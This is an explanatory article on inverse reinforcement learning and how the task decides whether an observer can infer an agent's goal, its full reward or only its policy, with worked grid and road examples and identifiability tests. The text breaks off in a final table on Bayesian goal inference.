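# Inferring an agent's goal or its full reward from behaviour: how the task decides what inverse reinforcement learning can recover

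## What an observer can try to infer from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of working out what an agent wants from a record of what it does. The agent may be a person, an animal, a robot or a program. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes down a reward, a number for how much the agent gains at each point, and an algorithm searches by trial and error for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. In the inverse problem, an observer sees the behaviour and has to infer the reward. Roboticists work on this problem because many tasks are easier to show than to put into numbers. Economists study a closely related problem to forecast how people will respond to a new tax, and some psychologists treat inverse reinforcement learning as a model of how people infer one another's intentions.

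How much an observer can infer from an agent's behaviour varies widely from task to task. Sometimes she can tell where the agent is heading but not what it would give up to get there.

### A small grid

Most work in the field models the agent's environment as a Markov decision process, in which the next situation depends only on the current one and the agent's action. An example with six cells is enough to show the parts of this model.

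| A (start) | B (mud) | C (café) |
|---|---|---|
| D | E | F |

The *states* are the cells, and the *actions* are moves to an adjoining cell. The walk ends at the café. The *dynamics* are the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to the next. Here every move succeeds, but on ice a move to the right might work eight times in ten and otherwise leave the walker in place. The *reward function* gives a number for each state and action: 10 for stepping into the café, −1 for stepping into the mud, and 0 for any other move. A *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. With γ = 0.9, a reward on the next move counts in full, a reward on the second move is multiplied by 0.9, and a reward on the third is multiplied by 0.81.

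A *policy* is the walker's rule, possibly random, for picking an action in each state, and a *demonstration* is a recorded sequence of her states and actions. To compare policies one needs long-run values. The value of an action, Q(s, a), is the reward it brings at once plus the discounted value of wherever it leads:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · Σ p(s′ | s, a) · V(s′)

The sum runs over the possible next states s′, p(s′ | s, a) is the probability of landing in each, and V(s), the value of state s, is the largest Q among the actions available there. From A, going right through the mud is worth −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8. Going down and around through D, E and F avoids the mud but reaches the café only on the fourth move, so it is worth 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29. An optimal walker therefore goes through the mud. The state values are 8 for A, 10 for B, 8.1 for D, 9 for E and 10 for F.

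### Where the inverse problem came from

Researchers asked whether an agent's objective could be inferred from its behaviour before the problem was called inverse reinforcement learning. According to *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021), Rudolf Kalman asked in 1964 whether an observer could recover the coefficients of an optimal controller's quadratic cost, and economists took up similar questions about utility in the 1970s. Stuart Russell posed the problem for machine learning in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* (1998). *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) defines it as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour in a Markov decision process. The paper covers both the case where the observer knows the whole policy and the more realistic case where she has only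 a finite set of demonstrations.

Researchers had both a scientific and a practical motive for inferring rewards from behaviour. Reinforcement learning looked promising as a model of how people and animals learn, but such a model needs a reward function, and an animal's reward function can't be observed directly. The practical motive was to build an agent that can "behave successfully in a particular domain", a phrase quoted in Rawat and Rust's (2026) survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. An early practical success was helicopter flight. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) describes how researchers used recordings to learn an expert pilot's preferences over 24 measured features of flight, then trained a remote-controlled helicopter on the resulting reward until it could fly advanced manoeuvres.

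Such rewards are weighted sums, and the coefficients, called *feature weights*, express the agent's trade-offs. In the grid, the features are reaching the café, with weight 10, and stepping in mud, with weight −1. These two numbers replace a rule covering every cell. Arora and Doshi report that Russell argued for learning the reward rather than the policy because a small change in the dynamics can make a learned policy useless while leaving the reward unchanged.

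### Three targets

Suppose the observer sees one walk, from A to B to C, and knows the map but not the rewards. She could try to infer any of three things.

The observer might want to infer only the *goal*. Suppose the walker is heading for either the café at C or a bench at F. The bench is three moves from A by either route, and the route through D avoids the mud, so an optimal walker who minds mud at all would never reach the bench through B. A first step to B therefore already points to the café. *Goal inference* is enough to predict where an agent will end up, or to help by going ahead and opening the door. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, proposed it as an account of how people understand each other. The observer assumes that others plan sensibly towards their goals, and uses Bayes' rule to infer those goals from their actions. Helping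 can also require more than knowing the goal. In Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues' *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a robot has to serve a person's whole reward function without knowing it at the outset.

The *reward* is harder to infer than the goal. Let m be the walker's dislike of mud, and take the café's 10 as known. The muddy route is worth 9 − m and the clean one 7.29, so the walk shows only that m is at most 1.71. Suppose a footbridge is then added, so that a move to the right from D lands in F. The clean route now takes three moves and is worth 8.1. A walker with m = 1 switches to it, while one with m = 0.5 still takes the muddy route. Although the goal has not moved, knowing it is not enough to predict the route. *Reward recovery* means estimating the reward values themselves. An observer needs them to judge trade-offs or to predict behaviour under new dynamics,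 which is called *transfer*.

Economists have long wanted to infer rewards for this reason. Denmark has for many years taxed new cars at one of the highest rates in the world, and the rate has varied so little that past sales alone offer almost no guide to what a lower one would do. Rawat and Rust describe how Gillingham and colleagues estimated Danish buyers' preferences under the high tax, then computed how the same buyers would behave under other rates. In the model, lowering the tax on new cars and raising the tax on petrol left most citizens better off, raised total revenue from cars and cut carbon emissions.

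The *policy* is the third target. In *behavioural cloning* the observer fits a model that maps states to actions by ordinary supervised learning and never estimates a reward. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) describes the method as collecting demonstrations, choosing a model, choosing a measure of the mismatch between the model's actions and the expert's, and minimising that mismatch. Behavioural cloning requires no theory of why the expert acts as she does, which is an advantage if the aim is to reproduce her behaviour in the same place. On the grid it yields "go right in A, go right in B". It gives no guidance for D, E and F, where she never went, and it gives the wrong actions for the m = 1 walker once the footbridge opens.

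### Why many rewards fit the same behaviour

Even an observer who knows the policy in every cell cannot determine the reward from it. The simplest reason is that if an agent gains the same amount whatever it does, every policy is optimal. On the grid, that amount must be zero, because the walker gains nothing once she has arrived, so a reward of zero everywhere is consistent with any behaviour. Ng and Russell treated this degeneracy as the key issue and suggested preferring rewards under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by a wide margin. This heuristic is sensible, but it reflects the observer's preference rather than evidence about the agent.

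Rescaling is another. Multiply the café's 10 and the mud's −1 by the same positive number and the best route stays the best.

*Potential shaping* is less obvious and does more damage. Choose any number Φ(s) for each state, its potential, with zero for states where the process ends, and change the reward to

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The added terms cancel in pairs along any walk, because the walker gains a cell's potential on entering it and loses the same potential on leaving. Only −Φ at the starting cell remains, so every route from that cell shifts by the same amount and the ranking of routes cannot change. Ng, Harada and Russell proved this in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999). They also proved a converse, that without further assumptions about the environment, any change to the reward other than shaping or rescaling may alter the optimal policy.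 Rescaling and shaping amount to multiplying the total return of a walk by a positive constant and adding a second constant. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes this correspondence exact.

The grid shows how different a reward can look after shaping. If the potential Φ of each cell is its value, then Φ is 8 at A, 10 at B, and so on.

| Move | Original reward | Shaped reward |
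|---|---|---|
| A to B | −1 | 0 |
| A to D | 0 | −0.71 |
| B to C | 10 | 0 |
| D to E | 0 | 0 |
| E to B | −1 | −1 |
| E to F | 0 | 0 |
| F to C | 10 | 0 |

The remaining moves, all steps backwards, have rewards between −0.9 and −2.8. The reward function no longer singles out the café and has no positive rewards, yet the optimal policy is unchanged in every cell.

An observer who wants only to reproduce the walk can safely use the right-hand column, but it gives the wrong prediction once the footbridge is built. The shaped table has 0 for going right from A and −0.71 for going down, so it predicts that the walker will keep to the mud, but she changes route. The error arises because the entry for moving right from D still contains the potential of E, where that move used to land. If the observer had kept Φ separate and recomputed the entry with the potential of F, the prediction would have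 been correct. But a reward estimated from behaviour does not show which part of it is potential, and Rawat and Rust give this as the reason why rewards that fit equally well in one environment can lead to different predictions in another. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) makes the same point about methods that learn from an optimal agent.

In a single environment with known dynamics, the ambiguity is even greater, because any m up to 1.71 also fits and most of those rewards are not shaped versions of one another. The set of all rewards that fit the behaviour is the *feasible reward set*. An observer can describe it exactly once they have chosen a *behaviour model*, an assumption about how the agent's reward produces its actions. A reward is *identifiable* if perfect knowledge of the behaviour would determine it up to some stated set of changes,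 such as rescaling.

Whether the remaining ambiguity matters depends on how the inferred reward will be used. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) give a test for this in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. The data suffice for a given use if any two rewards that would have produced the same data also give the same answer in that use. Planning on the old map passes this test for every shaped version of the reward, but planning on a new map may fail it. Lazzati and Metelli (2025) argue in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement* that the observer then needs another criterion for choosing among policies that fit the evidence equally well.

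### The soft-optimal agent

An optimal agent typically uses a single action in each state, so the observer learns which action is best but not by how much. A walker with m = 1.7 behaves exactly like one with m = 0.1. Strict optimality also fits real data badly, because different people in the same situation choose differently and the theory doesn't account for that.

Most methods therefore assume a *soft-optimal agent*, which picks better actions more often, with probabilities exponential in their long-run value:

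π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/λ) / Σ exp(Q(s, b)/λ)

The sum runs over all actions b available in state s. The temperature λ sets how random the agent's choices are. As λ falls towards zero, the choices become optimal, and as it grows, they approach an even split. The walker at A, whose two options are worth 8 and 7.29, goes right 67% of the time when λ = 1 and more than 99.9% of the time when λ = 0.1.

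The gain for the observer comes from turning the formula around. The ratio of two choice probabilities gives the difference between the two values:

Q(s, a) − Q(s, b) = λ · log( π(a | s) / π(b | s) )

A split of 67 to 33 at A means that the two routes differ in value by 0.71, if λ is 1. If the observer also knows that the café is worth 10, she can calculate that the muddy route is worth 7.29 + 0.71 = 8, and therefore that m = 1. After a single optimal walk, any value of m up to 1.71 was still possible.

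The agent has two versions, which differ in what Q means. Skalse and colleagues call an agent *Boltzmann-rational* if Q is the ordinary optimal value, as in the percentages above. In the *maximum causal entropy* version, the agent values future states knowing that it will act randomly there too, so λ · log Σ exp(Q(s, b)/λ) replaces the maximum in the definition of V(s). This version gives the same choice probabilities as a standard model in economics, in which people choose optimally but respond partly to things the observer cannot see. Rawat and Rust prefer the economists' interpretation because they find it unclear why anyone should care about the randomness of her own policy for its own sake.

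Watching a Boltzmann-rational agent removes some of the ambiguity. If the reward were zero everywhere, the walker at A would go each way half the time, so a 67 to 33 split rules that reward out. In *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Kim and colleagues argue more generally that the constant-reward example has given the false impression that no reward is ever identifiable. The scale of the reward remains ambiguous unless the observer knows λ, because doubling the rewards and the temperature together leaves every probability unchanged. Shaping also remains undetectable because it moves the values of all actions in a state by the same amount, as *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) shows for the maximum-entropy agent. In the shaped grid, the two options at A are worth 0 and −0.71, so the gap is still 0.71.

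### The order of work

Before running any algorithm, an observer with a set of demonstrations has to decide whether her purpose calls for the goal, the reward or only the policy. She then has to check whether the environment could reveal that target even with unlimited data. She should choose a method, or give up on the reward and clone the behaviour, only after these two steps. Last, she has to test both the reward and the behaviour model, preferably under dynamics that differ from those of the demonstrations. All of these steps matter for route choice on road networks and driving in traffic, where one may want to know where a driver is going, what the driver would trade for a quicker trip, or just how the driver will steer in the next few seconds.

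## Checking whether behaviour can reveal the reward

Suppose an observer watches a soft-optimal agent in one environment long enough to learn every choice probability π(a | s) and every transition probability p(s′ | s, a) by counting. She also knows the discount factor γ and the temperature λ. More data from this environment will not remove any ambiguity that remains, and an algorithm that still returns a single reward has picked it by a rule that doesn't come from the data. The observer can work out how much ambiguity to expect before she records any demonstrations, because it depends mostly on the environment and on the kind of reward she assumes.

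### One free number for every state

Cao and colleagues worked out the answer for the maximum causal entropy agent. Since V(s) = λ · log Σ exp(Q(s, b)/λ) for this agent, the formula for its choice probabilities shortens to

π(a | s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/λ)

Take logarithms, write Q as the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, and rearrange:

R(s, a) = λ · log π(a | s) + V(s) − γ · E[V(s′)]

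The expectation E is over the states the action may lead to. The observer knows everything on the right-hand side except V. By the theorem, she can replace V with any function v that assigns a number to each state, and the resulting reward will still produce exactly the policy she observed.

The proof starts by building R from an arbitrary v and supposing that the agent values next states by v. Then Q(s, a) = λ · log π(a | s) + v(s). Substituting this into the definition of V gives v(s) + λ · log Σ π(b | s), which equals v(s) because the probabilities sum to one. So v satisfies the equation that defines the agent's values. That equation has only one solution when γ is below 1, so v is the agent's value function, and the agent chooses actions with probabilities π.

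The simplest choice is v = 0 everywhere, which makes the reward λ · log π(a | s). If a walker at a fork goes right 67% of the time and down 33%, and λ is 1, this reward is −0.40 for going right and −1.11 for going down. It fits the behaviour perfectly but includes no term for the café or the mud. It describes an agent that likes each move exactly as much as it tends to make it and has no reason to look ahead.

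Suppose v is 1 in a single cell X and 0 elsewhere, with γ = 0.9 and moves that always succeed. Compared with the log-policy reward, every move out of X gains 1, staying in X gains 0.1, and every move into X from a neighbouring cell loses 0.9. One observer might conclude from the new reward that the agent enjoys being in X, and another that it dislikes entering X, but the agent behaves the same way under both rewards.

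These changes are potential shaping, with Φ equal to minus the change in v. The theorem shows that nothing else is ambiguous for a soft-optimal agent in a known environment. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (Kang, 2026) credits the result to Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar, who proved it in 2002 for the equivalent model in economics. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* extends it to the Boltzmann-rational agent and to rewards that depend on the state an action leads to. Those rewards have one further ambiguity, because only their average over the possible next states affects behaviour. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to general state spaces and adds that the reward is also undetermined in states the agent never visits.

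Counting unknowns and constraints gives the same answer. With n states and k actions, the reward consists of nk unknown numbers. The policy gives k probabilities per state, but they sum to one, so only k − 1 are independent. The policy therefore provides n(k − 1) constraints, which leaves n degrees of freedom in the reward.

In an 8 by 8 grid, an agent has five actions (up, down, left, right and stay), and a move into the outer edge leaves it where it is. The reward has 64 × 5 = 320 entries, one for each action in each cell. The policy fixes 64 × 4 = 256 of them, and 64 remain free. One of the 64 is harmless, because adding the same constant to every reward changes nothing in a task that never ends, but the other 63 can alter what the reward appears to mean.

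### What the policy settles anyway

Even with sixty-three free numbers in the reward, some questions have the same answer under every reward that fits. In particular, shaping cancels out of the difference in value between any two policies with the same start. Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026) use this in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*. They substitute log π for the unknown reward and compute how much better or worse one policy is than another under the agent's own reward. The same substitution lets them predict what the agent will do, and how much value it will lose, if someone removes an option from a platform or shortens a menu of medical treatments. The substitution fails in general if the dynamics or the discount factor change.

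A strictly optimal agent's behaviour reveals less about its reward. According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, in any environment with more than one state or more than two actions, some rewards share the same optimal policies but rank the other policies differently. An observer can therefore say what the agent would do, but often not which of two suboptimal plans it would prefer.

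An observer who needs the reward itself has to supply the missing n numbers from elsewhere. Economists usually do so with an *anchor action*, one action per state whose reward they assume they know. In John Rust's study of when a bus company replaces its engines, Kang explains, the anchor is replacement, and the cost of a new engine is part of the model. On the 8 by 8 grid the natural anchor is the stay action. If staying earns nothing, the formula for R, applied to that action, becomes 0 = λ · log π(stay | s) + V(s) − γV(s), and so

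V(s) = −λ · log π(stay | s) / (1 − γ)

With λ = 1 and γ = 0.9, a cell where the agent stays 20% of the time has value V = 16.1, and a cell where it stays 5% of the time has V = 30.0. Once V is known, all the other rewards can be calculated.

Kang calls the anchor a normalisation rather than a restriction, because any soft-optimal policy can be fitted by some reward that satisfies it. Behaviour therefore can never contradict the anchor, and any reason to believe it must come from elsewhere. Suppose the true reward for staying in one particular cell is 0.5 lower than the anchor assumes. The computed value of that cell is then too high by 0.5/(1 − γ) = 5, and the inferred rewards for every move into or out of it are also wrong, but the fit remains perfect.

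Other rules for choosing one reward from those consistent with the behaviour reflect the observer's preference, as Ng and Russell's wide-margin rule does. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) selects a least-squares solution and studies how accurately it can be estimated from finite data. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) looks for rewards that are sparse or have low rank.

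### Whole paths and single steps

In the same year as Cao and colleagues, *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reached a seemingly opposite conclusion, that the reward is often identifiable from a single environment. The paper calls a model *weakly identifiable* if perfect knowledge of behaviour determines the total reward of every path from a given start, up to a common constant. It calls a model *strongly identifiable* if that knowledge determines the reward of every step, up to a constant.

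Weak identifiability is easy to obtain when actions have deterministic outcomes and each episode lasts a fixed number of steps. With γ = 1, a maximum-entropy agent then follows each path with probability proportional to exp(total reward/λ). If one path is twice as common as another, its total reward is higher by λ · log 2, and the observer can compare all the paths in this way.

Recovering the reward for each step from the total rewards of paths means solving a system of linear equations. Each path gives one equation, whose coefficients count how often the path uses each state-action pair. We can solve for the step rewards if enough of these equations are independent, which depends on the paths the environment allows.

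Behaviour can fail to reveal the reward in a grid where the agent has no stay action and cannot move into the outer edge, which would also leave it in place. If the cells are coloured black and white like a chessboard, every move changes the colour. We can then add c to the reward of every action taken in a black cell and subtract c from every action taken in a white one. A path from a black start collects an extra c, −c, c, −c and so on, so its total changes by 0 if it has an even number of steps and by c if it has an odd number. All paths have the same number of steps, so their totals change by the same amount and the agent's behaviour stays the same. With discounting, subtracting c/γ instead of c in the white cells has the same effect.

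With the stay action restored, two-step episodes are enough to reveal c. An agent that starts on black and moves twice collects c − c = 0, while one that stays once and then moves collects 2c. This difference changes the ratio of the two paths' probabilities by a factor of exp(2c/λ), or about 2.7 when c = 0.5 and λ = 1.

To generalise the example, Kim and colleagues draw a *domain graph* with a vertex for every pair of state and action. An arrow runs from one pair to another if the first pair's action can lead to the second pair's state. The graph is *strongly connected* if every vertex can be reached from every other by following arrows. It is *periodic* if some whole number greater than 1 divides the length of every cycle, and *aperiodic* otherwise. They prove that a strongly connected, weakly identifiable model is strongly identifiable at some long enough horizon exactly when its graph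 is aperiodic. In such a graph, for any large enough number of steps, the agent can reach every vertex from the same start in exactly that many steps, so the paths are varied enough to separate the steps. The chessboard's graph is periodic because every cycle has even length, and an agent that starts on a black cell is always on black after ten moves.

By the theorem, we can test the model by checking that the greatest common divisor of all cycle lengths, called the period, is 1. To find the period without listing the cycles, we choose a starting vertex, find the distance d from it to every other vertex, and compute d(u) + 1 − d(v) for each arrow from u to v. The greatest common divisor of these numbers is the period. On the chessboard, each move takes the agent one cell nearer to the start or one cell further away, so the numbers are 0 and 2 and the period is 2. Adding a single stay action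 contributes the number 1, so the model passes. Adding a single diagonal move between adjoining rows also makes the model pass, because it creates a cycle of length three alongside the cycles of length two. The running time is proportional to the number of arrows.

### Why a deadline makes the difference

The 8 by 8 grid with a stay action is strongly identifiable by this test, yet it has 64 free numbers by Cao and colleagues' count. Both results are correct because they concern different tasks. Kim and colleagues assume that the episode stops after a known number of steps, that the agent receives no reward afterwards, and that the reward function is the same at every step. Cao and colleagues mainly treat a task that never ends, in which the agent uses the same policy throughout.

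A deadline helps because the agent's behaviour changes as the deadline approaches. On the last move, only the immediate reward matters, so the ratio of two actions' probabilities gives the difference between their rewards. This determines how the five actions in each cell compare, but leaves one unknown level per cell, 64 in all. On the move before last, the agent also cares where it will be for the final move, so its choice between two cells it can move to reveals the difference between their levels. On a grid without a stay action, the neighbours of a black cell are all white and those of a white cell are all black, so these comparisons are only between cells of the same colour. Two unknown levels remain, and the difference between them is the c of the chessboard example. With a stay action, an agent on a black cell chooses between that cell and white ones, which determines c and leaves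 only the overall constant unknown.

An unending task has no last move, so every choice depends on both the immediate reward and the rewards that follow. This combination is the same each time the agent returns to the cell. A stay action adds one known probability and one unknown reward, so the number of free values remains n.

Cao and colleagues discuss how the two papers relate and extend the finite-horizon result to random dynamics and to any known final reward. They also show that a horizon of d + 1 steps is enough if every move succeeds, the start has a self-loop (an action that leads back to the same state), and every state lies within d moves of the start. The farthest cell from a corner of the 8 by 8 grid is 14 moves away, so 15 steps are enough when starting there. But if the reward may change from step to step, the freedom returns in full, with a separate arbitrary value for every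 state at every time before the end.

The observer therefore has to ask whether her agent has a deadline that she knows. Kim and colleagues advise a neuroscientist who wants to learn what a mouse values to build a maze in which the mouse can stay still. This is good advice if each trial stops after a fixed number of steps and the mouse acts as though it knows when. If the mouse acts as though there is no deadline, or if the scientist pools early and late choices into one average policy, letting the mouse stay still is not enough to identify the reward.

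A trip to a destination without a deadline counts as an unending task here, even though the trip ends. All completed trips finish in the same place, so the potentials along the way cancel, as they did on the walk to the café, and the value of every cell before the destination can still be chosen freely. However, the observer can now detect a constant added to every step's reward, because adding −1, for example, penalises longer routes more than short ones.

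### When chance hides the reward

When the dynamics are random, behaviour may not reveal even the total reward of each path. Kim and colleagues give an example in which every action, in every state, sends the agent to a state drawn uniformly at random. One state gives 10 more reward than the others, whichever action the agent takes there. No action makes reaching that state more likely, so the agent has no reason to prefer any action and chooses uniformly at random. An agent with a constant reward would behave the same way, so behaviour cannot reveal that paths through the good state earn more than paths that avoid it.

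The example also refutes a formula that the paper describes as a common misconception, that a path's probability is proportional to the probability of its random transitions multiplied by the exponential of its reward. In this environment, the formula predicts that higher-reward paths occur more often, but no policy could make that happen.

An observer learns about the reward of a state only through actions that change the chance of reaching it. Many real environments contain variables that no action affects, such as the weather or a stock index. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) proves that if a state variable's next value depends only on its current value, an unrestricted reward is never identifiable, however many experts are observed in different environments. For example, a driver's braking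 can show how rain changes the way she trades speed against safety, but not how strongly she prefers dry days.

Moderate randomness does less harm to identifiability. Kim and colleagues left open which random environments are identifiable, and *Learning True Objectives* (Shehab, Aspeel and colleagues, 2024) gives a test for any environment with a finite horizon. The test has one linear equation for every time, reachable state and action, with the rewards and the agent's values at each time as unknowns. The reward is strongly identifiable if adding a constant is the only way to change it and still satisfy all the equations. The test runs in polynomial time. Checking the corresponding condition of Cao and colleagues directly would require going through every sequence of actions, and there are more than a billion of these with four actions and 15 steps.

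They tried the test on a grid of 5 by 5 cells with a horizon of 15. Each of four moves succeeded with probability 0.9, and otherwise the agent moved at random to a neighbouring cell or stayed put. The reward was strongly identifiable from any start. When they removed the chance of staying put, the reward was no longer strongly identifiable, just as on the chessboard. It was also not identifiable when the agent started in a strip of cells that it could leave but never re-enter, or in a left-hand column where a wall forced it to travel upwards. The ambiguity lay in the cells of the strip and the column. Cao and colleagues explain the extreme case, a state that the agent leaves at once and never returns to. Every path from that state collects its reward once, so raising that reward equally for all actions there does not change how the paths compare.

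### Rewards that depend only on the state

Assuming that the reward depends on the state alone, and not on the action, removes most of the freedom even without a deadline. R(s) is then the same for all actions in a state, so in the formula for R it cancels when the observer compares two of them:

λ · log( π(a | s) / π(b | s) ) = γ · ( E[V(s′) | s, a] − E[V(s′) | s, b] )

Each comparison measures the difference in value between the states two actions lead to. The observer can recover the reward up to a constant exactly when these differences determine V up to a constant. This means that only constant functions have, in every state, the same expected value under all actions.

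If every move succeeds, we can check whether the reward is identifiable by linking every two states that the agent can reach in one move from the same state. The reward is identifiable if these links connect all the states, directly or through other states. The 8 by 8 grid passes with a stay action, which links each cell to its neighbours. Without one, the grid splits into black and white cells, and adding c to the reward on one colour and subtracting it on the other again leaves behaviour unchanged. A self-loop therefore does help in an unending task, provided that the reward depends only on the state. Cao and colleagues show that the same check works under random dynamics if each state offers as many actions with independent effects as it has possible next states. In Kim's uniformly random world, every action has the same effect, so the check does not apply.

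This assumption can be tested, unlike an anchor. On the grid with five actions there are 256 comparisons and only 64 unknown values, so most policies fit no state-only reward. If no V satisfies the equations, either the agent's reward depends on its actions or the model of its behaviour is wrong. The first is likely on a road, where turning, braking and changing lanes have their own drawbacks.

### A rank test for feature weights

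Most applications estimate a few feature weights instead of 320 separate rewards. The reward is then R(s, a) = w · φ(s, a), where φ lists the features and w their weights. Whether the observer can recover w depends on how the agent's actions affect the features, including those of places it reaches much later.

The test follows from two identities in Kang: the recursion for Q under the agent's own policy, and the link between differences in Q and ratios of choice probabilities. Let μ(s, a) be the expected discounted total of each feature if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its usual policy. Let h(s, a) be the expected discounted total of −λ · log π over all later choices, which is the part of the value that comes from acting randomly. Then

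μ(s, a) = φ(s, a) + γ · E[μ(s′, a′)]

h(s, a) = γ · E[h(s′, a′) − λ · log π(a′ | s′)]

Q(s, a) = w · μ(s, a) + h(s, a)

Here the expectation covers both the next state s′ and the action a′ that the agent picks there. The observer can compute μ and h from the policy and the dynamics without knowing w. Subtracting the values of two actions gives an equation in which only w is unknown:

w · ( μ(s, a) − μ(s, b) ) = λ · log( π(a | s) / π(b | s) ) − h(s, a) + h(s, b)

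Let D be the matrix whose rows are the vectors μ(s, a) − μ(s, b), where b is a reference action chosen for each state s and a ranges over all other actions. With d features, the weights are identifiable exactly when D has rank d, or *full column rank*, which means that no nonzero combination of features has the same expected total whatever the agent does. An observer who doesn't know λ can then still recover the ratios between the weights. If D has lower rank, any vector in its null space can be added to w without changing the policy.

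Behaviour can reveal the weight of a state feature because two actions can lead to later states where that feature differs. The immediate difference, φ(s, a) − φ(s, b), is always zero for such a feature, so looking at it alone would suggest that the weight cannot be recovered. Suppose a driver reaches a junction from which three roads lead to her destination, with no further choices on the way and no discounting. Time and tolls accumulate only beyond the junction.

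| Road | Minutes | Toll (euros) | Compared with road 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0 | – |
| 2 | 15 | 2 | −5 minutes, +2 euros |
| 3 | 10 | 4 | −10 minutes, +4 euros |

The driver takes the three roads 21%, 32% and 47% of the time, and λ is 1. Weights of −0.2 per minute and −0.3 per euro predict these shares, but so do weights of −0.12 per minute and −0.1 per euro. A driver with the first pair of weights would pay 67 cents to save a minute, and a driver with the second would pay 1.20 euros. The last column of the table shows why the observer can't tell these drivers apart. Compared with road 1, road 3 saves twice as much time as road 2 for twice the extra toll, so D has rank 1. If the toll on road 3 were 3 euros, D would have rank 2, and the shares would determine both weights.

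In practice, a rank of 2 isn't always enough to estimate the weights accurately. With a toll of 3.99 euros the rank is still 2, but an error of 0.01 in the measured log-ratio between roads 3 and 1 moves the estimated toll weight by 1, more than three times its true size. Rolland and colleagues warn that rank is very sensitive to small errors in estimated dynamics, and such errors can make a rank-deficient matrix appear to have full rank. Once the features are rescaled to comparable units, the ratio of D's smallest singular value to its largest is a better guide than the rank.

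The rank test also reproduces the earlier counts. If every state-action pair on the 8 by 8 grid has its own feature, D has 256 rows and 320 columns, so at least 64 directions are free. If each cell has one feature instead, D has 64 columns, which sum to zero because the total time spent across all cells in an unending task is the same whatever the agent does. The resulting free direction is harmless, since it only adds the same constant to every cell's reward.

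If the reward depends only on suitable features, behaviour can reveal it even in an environment that fails the general test. In the grid with the walled column, Shehab and colleagues assumed that the reward depended only on the distances to two landmarks, a burger joint and a charging station. All four placements they show made the reward strongly identifiable, and three also determined the constant. These results rely on the assumption that nothing else matters to the agent. The observer can partly check this assumption when there are many more equations than weights, because a missing feature will often leave the equations without an exact solution.

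### What to check before recording anything

For a reward with given features, the rank test is the most direct check, but it requires at least a rough guess at the policy. Answering the questions below requires little more than a map of the environment and an idea of what the agent might care about.

| Property | Question | If the answer is no |
|---|---|---|
| Determinism | Do actions reliably change where the agent goes? | Look for states and variables that no action affects, and do not expect to learn their rewards. |
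| Horizon | Does each episode stop after a known number of steps, with a reward that stays the same throughout? | Expect one free number per state unless the reward is restricted. |
| Self-loops | Can the agent stay put, or are there cycles whose lengths have no common divisor? | Look for alternating patterns like the chessboard, which can survive even with a deadline or a state-only reward. |
| Coverage | Does the agent visit every relevant state, and can it reach those states at the same time step by different paths? | Treat rewards in unvisited or once-only states as unknown. |
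| State-only reward | Is it plausible that actions have no costs of their own? | Use an anchor action with a known reward, or a short list of features that passes the rank test. |

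## Inferring which goal an agent is pursuing

An observer who cannot recover an agent's reward can often still identify its goal, because she starts from a list of candidates. If the list has G goals, she has at most log2 G bits to learn, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. For example, if any cell of an 8 by 8 grid could be the goal, there are 64 candidates and at most six bits to learn. A reward on the same grid can leave 64 real numbers undetermined, however long she watches.

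Each goal on the observer's list stands for one particular reward, such as −1 for every step until the agent arrives, and she leaves the shaped versions of that reward off the list. She still cannot detect shaping from behaviour, but to infer the goal she only needs the listed candidates to predict different behaviour somewhere along the agent's path.

### Planning for every candidate

The usual procedure is *Bayesian inverse planning*, the approach of Baker and colleagues. The observer works through five steps:

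1. List the candidate goals.
2. Give each goal g a prior probability P(g), using anything she knows before the agent moves.
3. Plan for each goal in turn. This gives π(a | s, g), the probability that an agent who wants g takes action a in state s.
4. For each goal, multiply these probabilities over the observed moves to get the likelihood.
5. Multiply each likelihood by the prior, then divide by the sum over all goals.

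The result is the posterior, the probability of each goal given the moves:

P(g | moves) ∝ P(g) · Π π(a | s, g)

The dynamics enter only in step 3. Once the agent chooses an action, the probability of each next state doesn't depend on the agent's goal, so these probabilities cancel in step 5.

Suppose an agent stands at 0 on a line and moves one step left or right at a time. Its goal is at −3 or +3, and the observer thinks the two are equally likely. The agent picks each move with probability proportional to exp(−d), where d is the number of steps left to the goal after the move. This is a soft-optimal agent with λ = 1, a reward of −1 per step and no discounting. If the goal is +3, d is 2 after a step right and 4 after a step left, so the agent goes right with probability exp(−2)/(exp(−2) + exp(−4)) = 0.88. If the goal is −3, it goes right with probability 0.12.

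The posterior for +3 is therefore 0.88 after one step to the right. A second step to the right multiplies the odds by e² again, about 7.4, and raises the posterior to 0.98. The first step provides 0.47 of the one bit needed to identify the goal, and the second provides another 0.40.

If the goals are instead at +3 and +5, a step to the right is equally likely under either goal until the agent reaches +3. The posterior therefore does not change until the agent either stops there or walks on.

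| Steps to the right | P(+3) if the goals are −3 and +3 | P(+3) if the goals are +3 and +5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
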